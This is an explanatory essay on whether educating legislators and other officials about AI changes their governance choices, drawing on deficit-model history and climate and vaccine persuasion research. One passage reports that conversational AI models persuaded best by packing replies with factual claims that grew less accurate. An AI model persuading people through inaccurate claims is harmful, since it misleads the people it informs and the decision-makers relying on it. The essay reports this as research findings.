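# Does Teaching Decision-Makers About AI Change How They Govern It?

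## The question, and how an answer can be measured

Governments, universities and campaign groups now offer lessons on artificial intelligence to legislators, regulators and company directors. They mostly expect that decision-makers would govern AI differently, and better, if they understood it. British scientists held a similar view about science in general in the 1980s, and researchers have argued about it since then but tested it less often.

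A member of the US Congress who has never used an AI system may have to vote on a bill about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it* (Otterbein, Solender and Kight, 2026) found more than two dozen members and governors who never or rarely use AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the three frontier AI proposals before Congress in early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities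 grow, though most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

If she took a course first, she might learn what a test before release can detect and what it misses, which would help her judge whether government evaluators would catch more than the independent organisations the other two bills rely on. She might also learn how far the models had advanced in the previous 18 months, which would help her judge whether an 18-month wait is tolerable. A course would help her less in deciding how much delay to a useful product to accept to avoid a rare disaster, or whether Washington should license software at all. It would have no effect on a party leader who wants her to vote no, or a committee chair who never schedules the bill.

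A decision-maker is a person whose office lets them make or block a governance choice, such as a legislator, minister, regulator, judge or company director. A governance choice here means an official act that an outsider can observe, such as a vote, a co-sponsorship, a rule, a budget line, an enforcement action or a board resolution. Positive answers on a feedback form don't count, since they commit the person to nothing. Technical understanding means knowing how AI systems work, what they can do now, how they fail, and where experts disagree. A teacher who leaves out the disagreements is mostly passing on a position. The teaching may be a briefing, which is a single session of up to a few hours, or a course, which runs over days or months.

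### The deficit model and its critics

The simplest version of this expectation is called the deficit model, which holds that people reject expert advice mainly because they lack information, so supplying it should bring them round. Critics often trace the model to *The Public Understanding of Science*, a 1985 report by a group under Walter Bodmer, endorsed by the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. The report deals largely with schools, newspapers and museums, but it also covers people who make major decisions in industry and government. The group wanted members of Parliament to have a much better grasp of science. It suggested that the Parliamentary and Scientific Committee hold more meetings, at short notice if necessary, on the science behind issues about to be debated, much like today's legislative briefings on AI. Afterwards, according to PCST's retrospective of the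 same name, written a generation later, scientists and their allies advised or lobbied members and ministers on behalf of science in general and of particular projects.

It is less clear than critics tend to assume whether Bodmer's group believed the deficit model. The group expected wider understanding to improve public decisions, but "not because the 'right' decisions would then be made", and it wrote that consensus would not automatically follow. Brigitte Nerlich (2017), who works in science and technology studies, asked who was supposed to have held the view and what evidence there was for attributing it to them. It seems fairest to treat the model as an unstated hypothesis that many education programmes rely on. Its reputation still fell. A House of Lords committee criticised it in 2000, and when the Royal Society revisited the 1985 report in 2026, it described a field that had moved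 from one-way teaching to dialogue.

The sociologist Brian Wynne made the classic objection in *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992). He had interviewed hill sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, about the advice they received after the Chernobyl accident of 1986. Thunderstorms had dropped radioactive caesium on their pastures. Scientists and political leaders at first dismissed the effects as negligible. Six weeks later the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas. Scientists assured the farmers that the ban would last about three weeks, but it became indefinite. The scientists had relied on a model of clay soils, which lock caesium away, whereas the fells have acid peat, in which caesium stays mobile and recontaminates the lambs through the grass. Farmers who followed the advice to keep their sheep lost their compensation because they had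 not sold within the set period.

The farmers also knew things that the scientists did not. When researchers fenced sheep into test plots to see whether a mineral spread on the ground would bind the caesium, farmers warned that animals used to open fell would lose condition and spoil the experiment. The researchers ignored the warning and later quietly abandoned the trial for that reason. The farmers also lived beside the Sellafield nuclear complex, where the authorities had been secretive about a serious reactor fire in 1957. On Wynne's account, the farmers judged the advice in light of the record of the institutions behind it, and their doubts had little to do with a failure to follow the science.

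Interviews in one farming community cannot show how often resistance comes from distrust rather than ignorance, and a legislator facing an AI bill has nothing like a shepherd's first-hand expertise. But the Cumbrian farmers who doubted what they were told in the summer of 1986 were right to doubt it. Anyone who counts every unpersuaded official as a failure of teaching would have counted those farmers as failures too.

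### How far knowledge and attitudes go together

*Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (Allum, Sturgis and colleagues, 2008) is the best-known attempt to measure the link between scientific knowledge and attitudes to science. It used raw data from 193 national surveys conducted in 40 countries between 1989 and 2004. Respondents had taken a short factual quiz (do lasers work by focusing sound waves?) and answered questions about their attitudes to science or to particular technologies. For each survey, the researchers estimated how well quiz scores predicted attitudes among people of the same age, sex and education, and then pooled the resulting 499 estimates. Using raw data let them make the same adjustments throughout and avoid the bias that arises when journals publish only striking results.

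The pooled figure was 0.08, meaning that someone who scored one standard deviation above average on the quiz was typically 0.08 standard deviations more favourable to science. A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average. The figure is small but steady, falling only to 0.05 when the researchers added 200 imaginary results of exactly zero. It also varied by topic. General knowledge predicted general attitudes to science at 0.14, which would account for at most about 2% of the differences between people. It predicted attitudes to genetically modified food at roughly zero, and attitudes to environmental science slightly negatively.

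Knowledge of biology and genetics also went with more favourable views of modified food. Adding up the terms of the model gives an association of about 0.07, against 0.03 for general knowledge. Both numbers are so low that this is only a modest reason to think a legislator would gain more from lessons on how AI systems fail than from general computer literacy.

*Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis* (Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues, 2024) repeated the exercise on a 2018 survey of about 149,000 people in 144 countries. Better-informed people were more favourable to science in every country except Morocco, and the comparable figure was 0.158, close to the earlier 0.14. The measure of knowledge had only three items, one of which asked whether the person had ever heard of a vaccine, and the researchers think a better measure would have shown a stronger link.

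The link between knowledge of science and attitudes towards it is real and nearly universal, but weak. Neither study can show that knowledge causes the attitude. Allum and colleagues declined to offer a causal explanation, and Sturgis and colleagues point out that people who already like science may be the ones who learn about it. Both studies also measured the attitudes of the general public, which is far from measuring how decision-makers vote, since people can view science favourably without committing to any action.

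### Five steps from a lesson to a vote

A lesson has to succeed at several stages before it changes a governance choice. Psychologists have long divided persuasion into stages. In 1969 William McGuire listed presentation, attention, comprehension, yielding, retention and behaviour, according to *The Development of the Hierarchy of Effects*, a history of such models. According to The Communication Initiative, he elsewhere counted twelve. Five stages are enough for officials, and the table follows 100 invited legislators through them. All its numbers are invented to make the arithmetic easy.

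| Step | What it means for the legislator | Share who get through (invented) | Remaining of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | She comes to the course and follows it | 40% | 40 |
| Learning | She can answer questions she would have got wrong before | 75% | 30 |
| Belief | She changes her mind about what is true, such as how much a safety test can miss | 50% | 15 |
| Policy preference | She wants the law to do something different | 40% | 6 |
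| Official act | She votes, co-sponsors or amends differently | 33% | 2 |

No single step here looks disastrous, but only two people in a hundred act differently, because each share multiplies the one before it. If better teachers raised the share of attendees who learn the material from three-quarters to all of them, the final number would rise from two to fewer than three. If instead the organisers found a way for two-thirds of those with a new preference to act on it, perhaps by holding the course just before a committee drafts its bill, the number would rise to four. Learning is the easiest step for organisers to measure and improve, but in this example it has the least room left to improve.

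The steps separate things that people tend to mix up in conversation. A legislator can learn, and correctly state, what most experts think about a risk without believing they are right. She can believe that a model might help someone build a weapon and still prefer lawsuits after the fact to licences beforehand. The steps also simplify what happens in practice. A politician may vote differently with no change of belief, because a colleague asked her to or because the course gave her a good argument for something she already wanted. The share of people who get through each step may also change. If organisers press reluctant members to attend, fewer of the newcomers will probably be open to changing their minds. Even if only two participants in a hundred act on what they learned, that may be enough if one of them chairs the committee.

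### Why comparing the informed with the uninformed misleads

The obvious test, comparing legislators who took the course with those who did not, can overstate the course's effect because people already worried about AI are more likely to sign up. In an invented example, 100 members are invited and 40 attend. Ten of the 100 would have co-sponsored a safety bill without the course, and eight of those ten attend. The course then wins over two more attendees. Ten of the 40 attendees now co-sponsor (25%), compared with two of the 60 who stayed away (about 3%), a gap of about 22 percentage points. But 20% of the attendees would have co-sponsored anyway, so the course raised their rate by only five points, and the comparison overstates its effect more than fourfold.

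This error is called selection bias. It occurs when people choose whether to take the lesson and the reasons for their choice also affect the outcome. Statistical adjustment helps only with what researchers have measured. Allum and colleagues could adjust for age, sex and education, but few surveys record how worried a senator was about AI before being invited to a course. Comparing the same people before and after the course has a different weakness, because an AI accident in the news that month could also change their views.

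Random assignment deals with both problems. The organisers take 200 willing legislators and draw lots to choose the 100 who get an invitation. Because the choice is random, the two groups will on average contain the same number of worried members, ambitious members and members with a data centre in their district, and will also be alike in ways that nobody thought to record. The same news reaches both groups. Researchers who do this with people in their ordinary setting and then compare outcomes are running a field experiment.

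Suppose 12 of 100 invited legislators co-sponsor a bill, compared with 10 of 100 who were not invited. The average effect of the invitation is two percentage points. But only 40 of the invited legislators attended. If the invitation affected only those who attended, the two extra co-sponsors must be among those 40, so the average effect of attendance is two divided by 40, or five percentage points. A funder deciding whether to pay for the programme needs the first number, because it includes people who don't attend. A teacher asking whether the course works for those who take it needs the second, which rests on more assumptions. If an attendee persuades a colleague who was not invited, the difference between the groups shrinks and the course looks less effective than it was. Chance in who gets invited could also easily produce or hide a difference this small, so a real test needs a carefully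 planned sample size.

### If knowledge is not the obstacle, what is?

The deficit model predicts that officials will act on what they learn. Four other explanations predict that learning will fail to lead to action, each in a different way.

If values are the obstacle, legislators will pass the quiz and keep their preferences, and those who began on opposite sides may end further apart. Sturgis and colleagues note earlier studies in which knowledge was associated with support for a contested technology in the population as a whole but not among conservatives or religious people. If the obstacle is trust, the same facts will change beliefs when they come from one speaker but not from another, as the Cumbrian farmers would have expected. If it is incentives, a legislator will tell an interviewer in confidence that she now favours the bill, then vote against it because of her party, her donors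 or her voters. Lack of power is the easiest obstacle to mistake for a failed lesson, because the legislator wants the bill and would vote for it, but it never reaches the floor. These obstacles can act together, and researchers cannot tell them apart from the final vote alone, so they have to measure each step.

Researchers also have to decide what would count as success. More understanding need not produce support for stricter rules, though advocates of AI education often assume it will. A legislator who learns how much a safety test can miss might vote for tougher tests, or against a bill that relies on tests. One who arrives frightened by a film may leave calmer. Allum and colleagues cite a 1992 British study in which people who knew a lot about agricultural biotechnology held both the most favourable and the most hostile views of it, which suggests that knowledge sometimes strengthens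 opinions without pushing them all in the same direction. In that case an average can hide the whole effect. If a course moves five legislators towards a bill and five away from it, the difference in support between invited and uninvited legislators is zero, although ten votes have changed.

One partial remedy is to ask each legislator, before random assignment, what she wants a law on AI to achieve, and later to check whether her vote serves that aim. This comes closer to measuring what Bodmer's group hoped for, which was decisions that are better by the decision-maker's own standards. It is harder than counting yes votes, and honest scorers may disagree about whether a bill serves a given aim.

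## Climate change: when knowledge meets values

Researchers who study how learning affects belief have often focused on climate change, because Americans have had easy access to the science for decades and still disagree about it along political lines. A common explanation is motivated reasoning, which means judging evidence by whether it suits one's group, interests or earlier position. Some of the best-known studies suggested that knowledge widens the disagreement. If that were right, teaching legislators about AI might leave them further apart.

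### The best informed were the most divided

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, tested whether people who understand science better worry more about climate change, as the deficit model predicts. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and his team asked a representative sample of 1,540 American adults to rate the risk from climate change from 0 (none) to 10 (extreme). Respondents also took a short quiz on physics and biology (are electrons smaller than atoms?), solved word problems that measured numeracy, or skill with numbers, and answered questions about their values. The team labelled people "hierarchical individualists" if they accepted social rank and disliked limits on personal choice, and "egalitarian communitarians" if they wanted less inequality and more collective action.

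People who scored higher on the science quiz or on numeracy were very slightly less worried about climate change. The correlations were −0.05 and −0.09, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. Values mattered far more. Hierarchical individualists rated the risk at 3.15 on average, while egalitarian communitarians rated it at 7.4. This gap was widest among the people who knew most. Higher scores went with a little more worry among egalitarian communitarians (0.08) and a little less among hierarchical individualists (−0.12). Opinions on nuclear power showed the same pattern.

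Kahan and his team attributed this to personal incentives. An ordinary person's opinion has no effect on the climate, but it affects how her friends and colleagues treat her. They may shun an Oklahoma oil refinery worker who worries about warming, or an English professor in Boston who calls the scientific consensus a hoax. Both benefit from holding their group's view, and people who are good with evidence are better at finding support for that view.

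The pattern is well known but weak, since a correlation of −0.12 accounts for about 1.4% of the variation between people. Like the surveys of general science knowledge, this one cannot show causation, and its quiz had no questions about climate. The explanation also fits a legislator only partly. Her vote might decide a bill, so her errors matter to everyone, but she could lose her seat if she offends her own side.

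### The skin cream and the gun ban

To test the idea, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, gave 1,111 American adults a small table of results from a made-up study. Some saw a trial of a skin rash cream, and others saw a comparison of cities that had and had not banned concealed handguns. The numbers were always the same, but the team switched the column headings so that the results showed the cream or the ban helping in some versions and doing harm in others. The table below shows one gun version, with the numbers as reprinted in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* and the shares calculated from them.

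| | Crime rose | Crime fell | Share of cities where crime rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with the ban | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Cities without it | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Most people compare 223 with 75, or 223 with 107, and conclude that the ban made crime worse. The correct comparison is between the shares of cities where crime rose. That share was smaller among cities with the ban, so the table supports the ban. The team chose the numbers so that either shortcut would mislead, and 59% of all respondents answered wrongly.

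Numeracy helped people read the skin cream table whichever result it showed. Of the most numerate tenth, 75% read that table correctly, but only 57% read the gun table correctly. On guns, numerate people did much better than others when the right answer suited their politics, but hardly better when it did not. In the team's statistical model, highly numerate partisans were 45 percentage points more likely to read the gun table correctly if the correct reading favoured their side. Among the less numerate, the gap was 25 points. Kahan interpreted this to mean that skilled people did the arithmetic only when they disliked the obvious answer.

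The claim that skill makes bias worse depends on the difference between those two gaps, which was 20 points with a margin of error of 16. The true difference could have been as low as 4 points, so the result needed repeating.

### Repeating the experiment

In Australia, Nurse and Grant gave 504 adults a version about climate risk and found the same effect. Most other teams did not. *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample* (Connor, Sullivan and colleagues) found that 746 Western Europeans favoured answers that suited them, but that the more numerate were no more biased than the rest. *Interpreting politically charged numerical information* (Baker, Patel and colleagues, 2020) reported the same for Americans. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022) gave 1,114 people tables on masks, vaccines and lockdowns, and Democrats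 and Republicans did equally well.

Kahan and Ellen Peters replied that small or unrepresentative samples might miss the effect. To address that objection, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, used the original numbers with 2,355 Americans, twice the original sample, from a panel that one of the original authors had agreed was representative enough. They also added health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxation to gun control. Respondents were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their side, but numeracy improved accuracy by almost exactly the same amount whether the answer suited them or not. On gun control, the original topic, the bias appeared in the less numerate half of respondents but not clearly in the more numerate half, which is, if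 anything, the reverse of what Kahan had found. Among earlier replication attempts, Stagnaro and colleagues counted one independent success, six failures and three mixed results.

Most of these teams found a modest bias towards one's own side, but there is little reason to think that skill with numbers makes it worse. Training officials to read data is therefore unlikely to backfire. Making the data easier to read may also help. In the conference poster *Motivated Numeracy*, Lindholm, Isohanni and Svenson (2023) reported that bias fell significantly when they simplified the problem. Giving legislators shares instead of raw counts in briefings removes the easiest mistake.

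### Which topics divide educated people

The failed replications do not refute the survey finding from 2012. More educated Americans do disagree more than less educated ones, but only on some topics. Drummond and Fischhoff (2017), in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, examined six topics using the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey. On stem cell research, the Big Bang and human evolution, the gap between liberals and conservatives was wider among people with more education, and so were religious divisions. On climate change, the political gap was wider among people who had taken more science courses and among those who scored higher on a science quiz. On nanotechnology and genetically modified food, education did not widen the gap. Both topics had caused controversy, but neither had become part of a broader political or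 religious conflict.

The climate result comes from only 141 respondents, against 2,058 for evolution, so the contrast between topics is more reliable than any one figure. General schooling went with wider gaps, but greater knowledge of climate change or nanotechnology in particular did not. This distinction is relevant to a course on AI, though 141 respondents are too few to settle it for climate.

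Drummond and Fischhoff suggest that better-educated people may be better at defending what they already think, or may just be more confident, including about things they do not know. The second explanation would account for earlier findings that people who merely believe they know a lot of science are also more polarised. Among both liberals and conservatives, people who trusted scientists more were more likely to accept their findings on all six topics.

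### Both sides move, and the gap stays

The political scientist Alexander Coppock has repeatedly tested how people's views change when they are shown information. His main finding, in *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), is that partisans on either side change their views roughly in parallel. The book draws on 23 randomised experiments, according to EGAP's *Alexander Coppock*. His earlier dissertation, *Positive, Small, Homogeneous, and Durable* (2016), found that people moved in small steps towards the information they received, whatever their background. If motivated reasoning were as strong as its reputation, a conservative who read a good argument for climate policy would instead become more opposed to it.

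Updating means changing one's mind in the direction of new evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Democrats support a climate bill at 70 out of 100 and Republicans at 30, and that both read the same article. If each group moves up by four points, the article has taught both groups equally well, but they are still 40 points apart. The article would be a failure if judged by whether it produced agreement, but it would matter a great deal to a party whip, because a few members near the middle may have switched from no to yes.

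*Contested science* describes an experiment in which 11.9% of participants held their existing view on climate change more strongly after reading evidence, and 8.76% did so on nanotechnology. These are minorities, and a stronger view may be what the evidence warrants.

Many studies have tested the effect of telling people that about 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet. Van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2022) pooled 43 experiments that told people about scientific agreement on climate change, genetically modified food or vaccines. The messages moved people's estimates of scientific agreement by about half a standard deviation, but their own beliefs about the facts by only about 0.12 standard deviations. Similarly, in an experiment with more than 10,000 people in 27 countries, Većkalov and colleagues (2024) found that messages about the climate consensus corrected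 mistaken impressions of it and slightly raised belief in climate change and worry about it, but had no direct effect on support for public action.

### Belief, policy support and action in 63 countries

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested the later steps on a much larger scale. The researchers asked behavioural scientists for their best methods of promoting climate action and chose 11, including a message about scientific consensus. They randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of the methods or to a passage from a literary text, and measured four outcomes. The last was real work, the dull task of screening pages of numbers, and the researchers paid for a tree for each page a participant finished.

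| Outcome | Best method | Gain over the control group | Effect on people who doubted climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change (0–100) | Making it feel closer in place and time | 2.3 points | Some methods worked |
| Support for climate policy (0–100) | Writing a letter for a child to read in the future | 2.6 points | Little, apart from the letter |
| Willingness to share a climate fact online | Gloomy messages that stir negative emotion | 12.1 points | Gloomy messages worked here too |
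| Pages of work done to plant trees (0–8) | None | None, and several methods reduced it | No gain |

Different methods worked best for different outcomes, and the method that most strengthened belief in climate change appeared to reduce tree planting. Gloomy messages made people more willing to share facts, but lowered support for climate policy among people whose belief was low or moderate to begin with. A programme that tests only what its audience believes could therefore choose the wrong lesson for changing what they do.

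Two features of the design make the tree-planting result look worse than it was. Half of all participants completed the maximum eight pages, so they could not do more. The methods that reduced tree planting also took the longest, so people may have run out of patience. In an exploratory analysis that adjusted for time, five methods increased tree planting, including the consensus message. Average belief was about 86 out of 100 and support for climate policies about 72, so both had less room to rise than they would in a hostile audience. A later contest of the same kind, *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, found that telling people their own carbon footprint, a method that environmental agencies widely promote, did not change their behaviour.

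### Answering a person's own reasons

Most of these trials showed everyone the same text for a few minutes. A conversation can respond to what a particular person thinks, and AI systems have made it cheap to test conversations on thousands of people. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to describe it and their evidence for it. An AI model then argued against that evidence for three rounds, while a comparison group chatted with it about a neutral topic. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the drop was just as large two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 99.2% of them true.

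In *Just the facts* (2025), the same three researchers gave the model different instructions. The effect persisted under most of them but disappeared when the model was told to persuade without facts or evidence. Boissin and colleagues (2025) found that the conversations worked about as well when people thought they were talking to a human expert. Both results count against the idea that people with firm beliefs ignore facts. Such people may rarely have met anyone who knew enough to answer their particular reasons.

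But an argument full of factual claims can also mislead. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain, across 707 political issues. The models persuaded best when they filled their replies with factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Persuasion is therefore a poor measure of teaching. The participants were members of the public who gave the study a few minutes and had no party leader to answer to, and a change in belief does not necessarily lead to an official act.

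### Careful people who trust different sources

The studies so far mostly treat disagreement as a sign of bias. In *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation*, Druckman and McGrath (2019) argue that the evidence fits equally well with people who are trying to be accurate but differ over which sources are credible.

Two hypothetical legislators, Ann and Ben, each think there is a 50% chance that droughts in their region will get worse. A government scientist reports that they will. Ann thinks the scientist would say so 90% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false. Ben thinks the scientist's office has an agenda, so he puts the figures at 90% and 80%. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, each of them multiplies the odds by the ratio of their two figures. Ann goes from even odds to 9 to 1, or 90%. Ben goes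 to 9 to 8, or about 53%. After a second, independent report with the same finding, Ann reaches 99% and Ben 56%.

Neither Ann nor Ben has made a mistake in reasoning, and both have moved towards the evidence. Yet they began in agreement and have moved further apart with each new report. Educated people have usually seen more reports, so they could show the widening gap that Kahan and his team found even if nobody were defending a group. People in Coppock's experiments moved in parallel, which suggests that trust seldom differs as sharply as it does between Ann and Ben, at least for the messages he tested. A person may also decide that a scientist is unreliable because they dislike his conclusion, and then differences in trust are hard to separate from defence of a group.

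The two explanations still lead to different advice. If Ben is defending his party's position, a better speaker would make little difference. If he distrusts the speaker, the organisers should find someone he does trust, such as an engineer from his district or a member of his own party. In a survey experiment on the climate consensus, corrections were most persuasive when they came from Republicans, who were speaking against their party's interest.

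### Party leaders and public concern

Voters also take their lead from politicians and other prominent figures, whose signals about which position to take are called elite cues. Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins (2012), in *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, combined 74 surveys into a quarterly index of Americans' concern about climate change from 2002 to 2010, and checked whether elite cues and other influences moved with it. Extreme weather had no effect, and the spread of scientific information had only a minimal one. What politicians said and did about climate, along with the state of the economy, mattered most. Media coverage mattered too, but it largely followed those two factors.

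Nine years give only 36 quarterly readings, which is not many for separating so many influences, and politicians follow public opinion as well as lead it. Still, the contrast is large enough to suggest that an hour spent teaching a party leader may do more for public understanding than an hour spent teaching voters. It also makes politicians a special case, because they receive cues like everyone else but a few of them also send cues. Being better informed does not free them from party influence. *Understanding factual belief polarization* cites evidence that well-informed American officials hold more accurate factual beliefs than ordinary citizens, but that on some issues their beliefs are also more in line with their party.

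### Margaret Thatcher's seminar

Few heads of government have been as well equipped to follow climate science as Margaret Thatcher, Britain's Conservative prime minister from 1979 to 1990. She had studied chemistry at Oxford and worked as a research chemist before turning to law and politics. Crispin Tickell, a diplomat who had written a book on climate in the 1970s, encouraged her interest in the subject. In September 1988 she told the Royal Society that humanity might unwittingly have begun a vast experiment with the planet. On 26 April 1989 she held a day-long seminar in Downing Street, where scientists briefed her and her ministers on global warming.

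Official acts followed. In November 1989 she called for an international climate convention in a speech to the United Nations. In May 1990 she opened the Hadley Centre, a new government institute for climate prediction and still one of the world's leading ones. The same day she offered to bring Britain's carbon dioxide emissions back to their 1990 level by 2005 if other countries did their share. The target was cautious, since the European Community agreed that autumn to reach the same level by 2000.

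The seminar did not give Thatcher her beliefs, because she had given the Royal Society speech seven months earlier. It may have had more effect on the ministers she made attend. The policy also suited her because she favoured nuclear power, which emits little carbon, and had fought a year-long strike by the coal miners' union. Her scientific training probably helped her take the evidence seriously, but with only one case we cannot separate its effect from that of her other reasons.

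She later changed her mind about much of this. In *Statecraft* (2002), she attacked climate alarm, praised George W. Bush for rejecting the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on emissions, and described the issue as an excuse for global socialism. She still knew her chemistry, but between 1990 and 2002 the proposed remedies had come to mean international targets and regulation, which she had always disliked, and the issue had become identified with the left. Her case shows that a decision-maker can act on knowledge and later retreat, without losing the knowledge, when the policies that seem to follow from it change.

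### What carries over to AI

Most of this research took place years after climate change became a party issue. Before that, in 1988, George H. W. Bush, a Republican running for president, promised to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". Kahan and his team wrote in 2017 that very few facts become symbols of group identity, and that Americans do not divide by party over antibiotics or the radiation from mobile phones. On such subjects the team expects people who understand science better to make better use of it. Courses on AI should therefore do better than the climate record suggests, as long as AI remains more like nanotechnology than climate change. Party leaders may change that, and American politicians have begun to take sides on some AI questions. This is a reason to teach legislators early, and to include members of both parties as students and as speakers.

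A consensus message about AI would have to be much narrower than one about climate change. Climate teachers can truthfully say that nearly all the relevant scientists agree on the main point, but AI researchers disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is and how soon it might come. A teacher who claimed otherwise would be wrong, and would lose the trust of any legislator who checked. Teachers can still present narrower points on which experts agree, such as the fact that passing a safety test does not prove a model safe, and describe the rest as disputed.

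The parallel movement that Coppock found probably carries over to AI, since it appeared across many political topics. Good information on AI should move sceptical and worried legislators slightly in the same direction and leave most of their disagreement in place. A course will rarely end an argument about whether to license AI models, but it might change the result of a close vote.

Conversations that answer a person's own objections look like the most promising format, and a legislator could now have one with an AI model at any time. But when the subject is AI, the company that built the model may be one the bill would regulate, so Ben would be right to ask who trained it.

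## Vaccines: when changed beliefs do not change behaviour

Most climate studies measure only what people believe or say they support. Vaccine studies can also measure what people do, because vaccination is a definite act that clinics record. Parents can usually arrange it themselves, without a party leader or committee chair who could block them, so if accurate beliefs lead easily to action anywhere, they should do so here.

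### When a belief decides an action

A corrected belief changes a decision only if the decision depended on it. A mother might put off her son's measles vaccine because she thinks it may cause autism, but also because she distrusts the manufacturer. If a leaflet convinces her that the vaccine does not cause autism, a researcher who asks her about autism will record a success. Her son will stay unvaccinated, though, because her distrust is reason enough. The leaflet will not change what her neighbour does either, because he always meant to vaccinate. Nor will it help a parent who has no doubts but keeps forgetting to book.

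A vote on an AI bill can work the same way. A legislator may oppose licences for AI models both because she thinks safety tests are useless and because she expects licences to protect big companies from small ones. If a course changes her mind only about the tests, she still has her second objection, so her vote probably won't change.

Even people who change their intentions often fail to act on them. Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran (2006) pooled 47 experiments in which a programme changed what people intended to do. On average, the programmes moved intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by only 0.36. People forget, run out of time or meet an unexpected obstacle.

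### Correcting the myths about autism and flu

In 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield published a paper suggesting that the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) might cause autism. Large studies found no link and the journal retracted the paper in 2010, but many parents still worried. In *Effective messages in vaccine promotion* (2014), Brendan Nyhan, Jason Reifler and colleagues randomly assigned 1,759 American parents to a control group or to one of four messages promoting the vaccine. One message corrected the autism claim, using text from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Another described the diseases that the vaccine prevents. The third showed pictures of sick children, and the fourth was a mother's account of a baby who nearly died of measles.

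None of the four messages made parents more likely to say they would vaccinate a future child. The correction reduced the number of parents who believed vaccines cause autism. But among the parents who had been most hostile to vaccines, only 45% of those who received it said they were very likely to vaccinate, compared with 70% in the control group. The story about the baby increased fear of side effects. *Education, Healthy Ageing and Vaccine Literacy*, a later review, called the results disappointing.

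Nyhan and Reifler found something similar with flu in 2015. In their survey of about 1,000 Americans, 43% thought the flu vaccine could give them flu. A correction adapted from the CDC's website reduced that belief and made people less likely to call the vaccine unsafe. Most people's plans did not change, but among those most worried about side effects, the share who said they were likely to get vaccinated fell from 46% to 28%.

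In these two trials, sceptics accepted the correction, but their stated intention to vaccinate fell. The trials became famous as evidence that facts make sceptics more sceptical, and later writers sometimes misreport them. *Correcting misinformation by health organizations during measles outbreaks*, for example, describes sceptics forming stronger negative opinions after reading the corrections. Nyhan and his team suspected motivated reasoning, in which parents who lost one argument against the vaccine recalled others to defend the choice they had already made. In the invented example, the leaflet would have settled the mother's worry about autism but reminded her how much she distrusts the manufacturer.

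Corrections may also change beliefs less reliably than they seem to. In *A self-affirmation exercise does not improve intentions to vaccinate among parents*, Reavis, Ebbs and colleagues (2017) gave 585 parents either a correction of the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism or a passage about feeding birds. The correction made parents less likely to think that vaccines have serious side effects, but no less likely to believe the autism claim. The researchers had first asked some parents to reflect on their own values, hoping to make them less defensive. This did not help parents with negative views of vaccines, and may have lowered their intention to vaccinate.

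### Does correcting people backfire?

If corrections often made sceptics less willing to act, teaching would be risky as well as weak. One reason to expect this was motivated reasoning, and the other was that people might remember the wrong part of the lesson. *Going with the Grain of Cognition* describes an early experiment in which people read a flyer listing myths and facts about the flu vaccine. They could tell the two apart straight afterwards, but 30 minutes later most had trouble doing so. Health agencies took this as a warning against repeating a myth to refute it.

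Pluviano, Watt and Della Sala (2017), in *Misinformation lingers in memory*, supported the warning. They compared a list of myths and facts, a set of fact boxes and pictures of unvaccinated sick children, and measured beliefs immediately and seven days later. All the methods were ineffective, and they often strengthened false beliefs and weakened the intention to vaccinate. But *Correcting vaccine misinformation* repeated and extended the experiment, and the results largely supported its predictions that corrections would reduce false beliefs and that any relapse over time would stop short of where people had started. The political scientist Kathryn Haglin repeated the 2015 flu trial with the same materials and found no backfire either. *COVID-19 myth-busting* reviews several other studies that failed to find the memory effect, along with recent studies in which restating the myth helped.

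Nyhan has since changed his emphasis. In a 2021 article, *Why the backfire effect does not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, he wrote that researchers and journalists had exaggerated how general the effect was. He concluded that corrections usually make beliefs somewhat more accurate, but that the gains often fade or are undone by what politicians and the media say next.

The drops in the 2014 and 2015 trials appeared in subgroups, which are smaller than the full sample and so produce more flukes. These drops may have been chance, or may reflect something that happens occasionally among very worried people. Either way, an organiser has little reason to fear that a truthful lesson will do harm. The other finding, that a correction can change the belief it addresses without increasing vaccination, has held up better.

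### Reminders, defaults and rules

*Increasing Vaccination*, a 2017 review by the psychologist Noel Brewer and four colleagues, sorts ways of raising vaccination rates into three groups. Some programmes try to change what people think and feel. Others work through social processes, such as what friends and neighbours do. The rest act on behaviour directly, by making vaccination easier, automatic or compulsory. The last group works best, according to a summary by the review's publisher, the Association for Psychological Science. People who think a disease is likely or serious do get vaccinated more often, but few trials had changed those beliefs, and the ones that did had little effect on vaccination.

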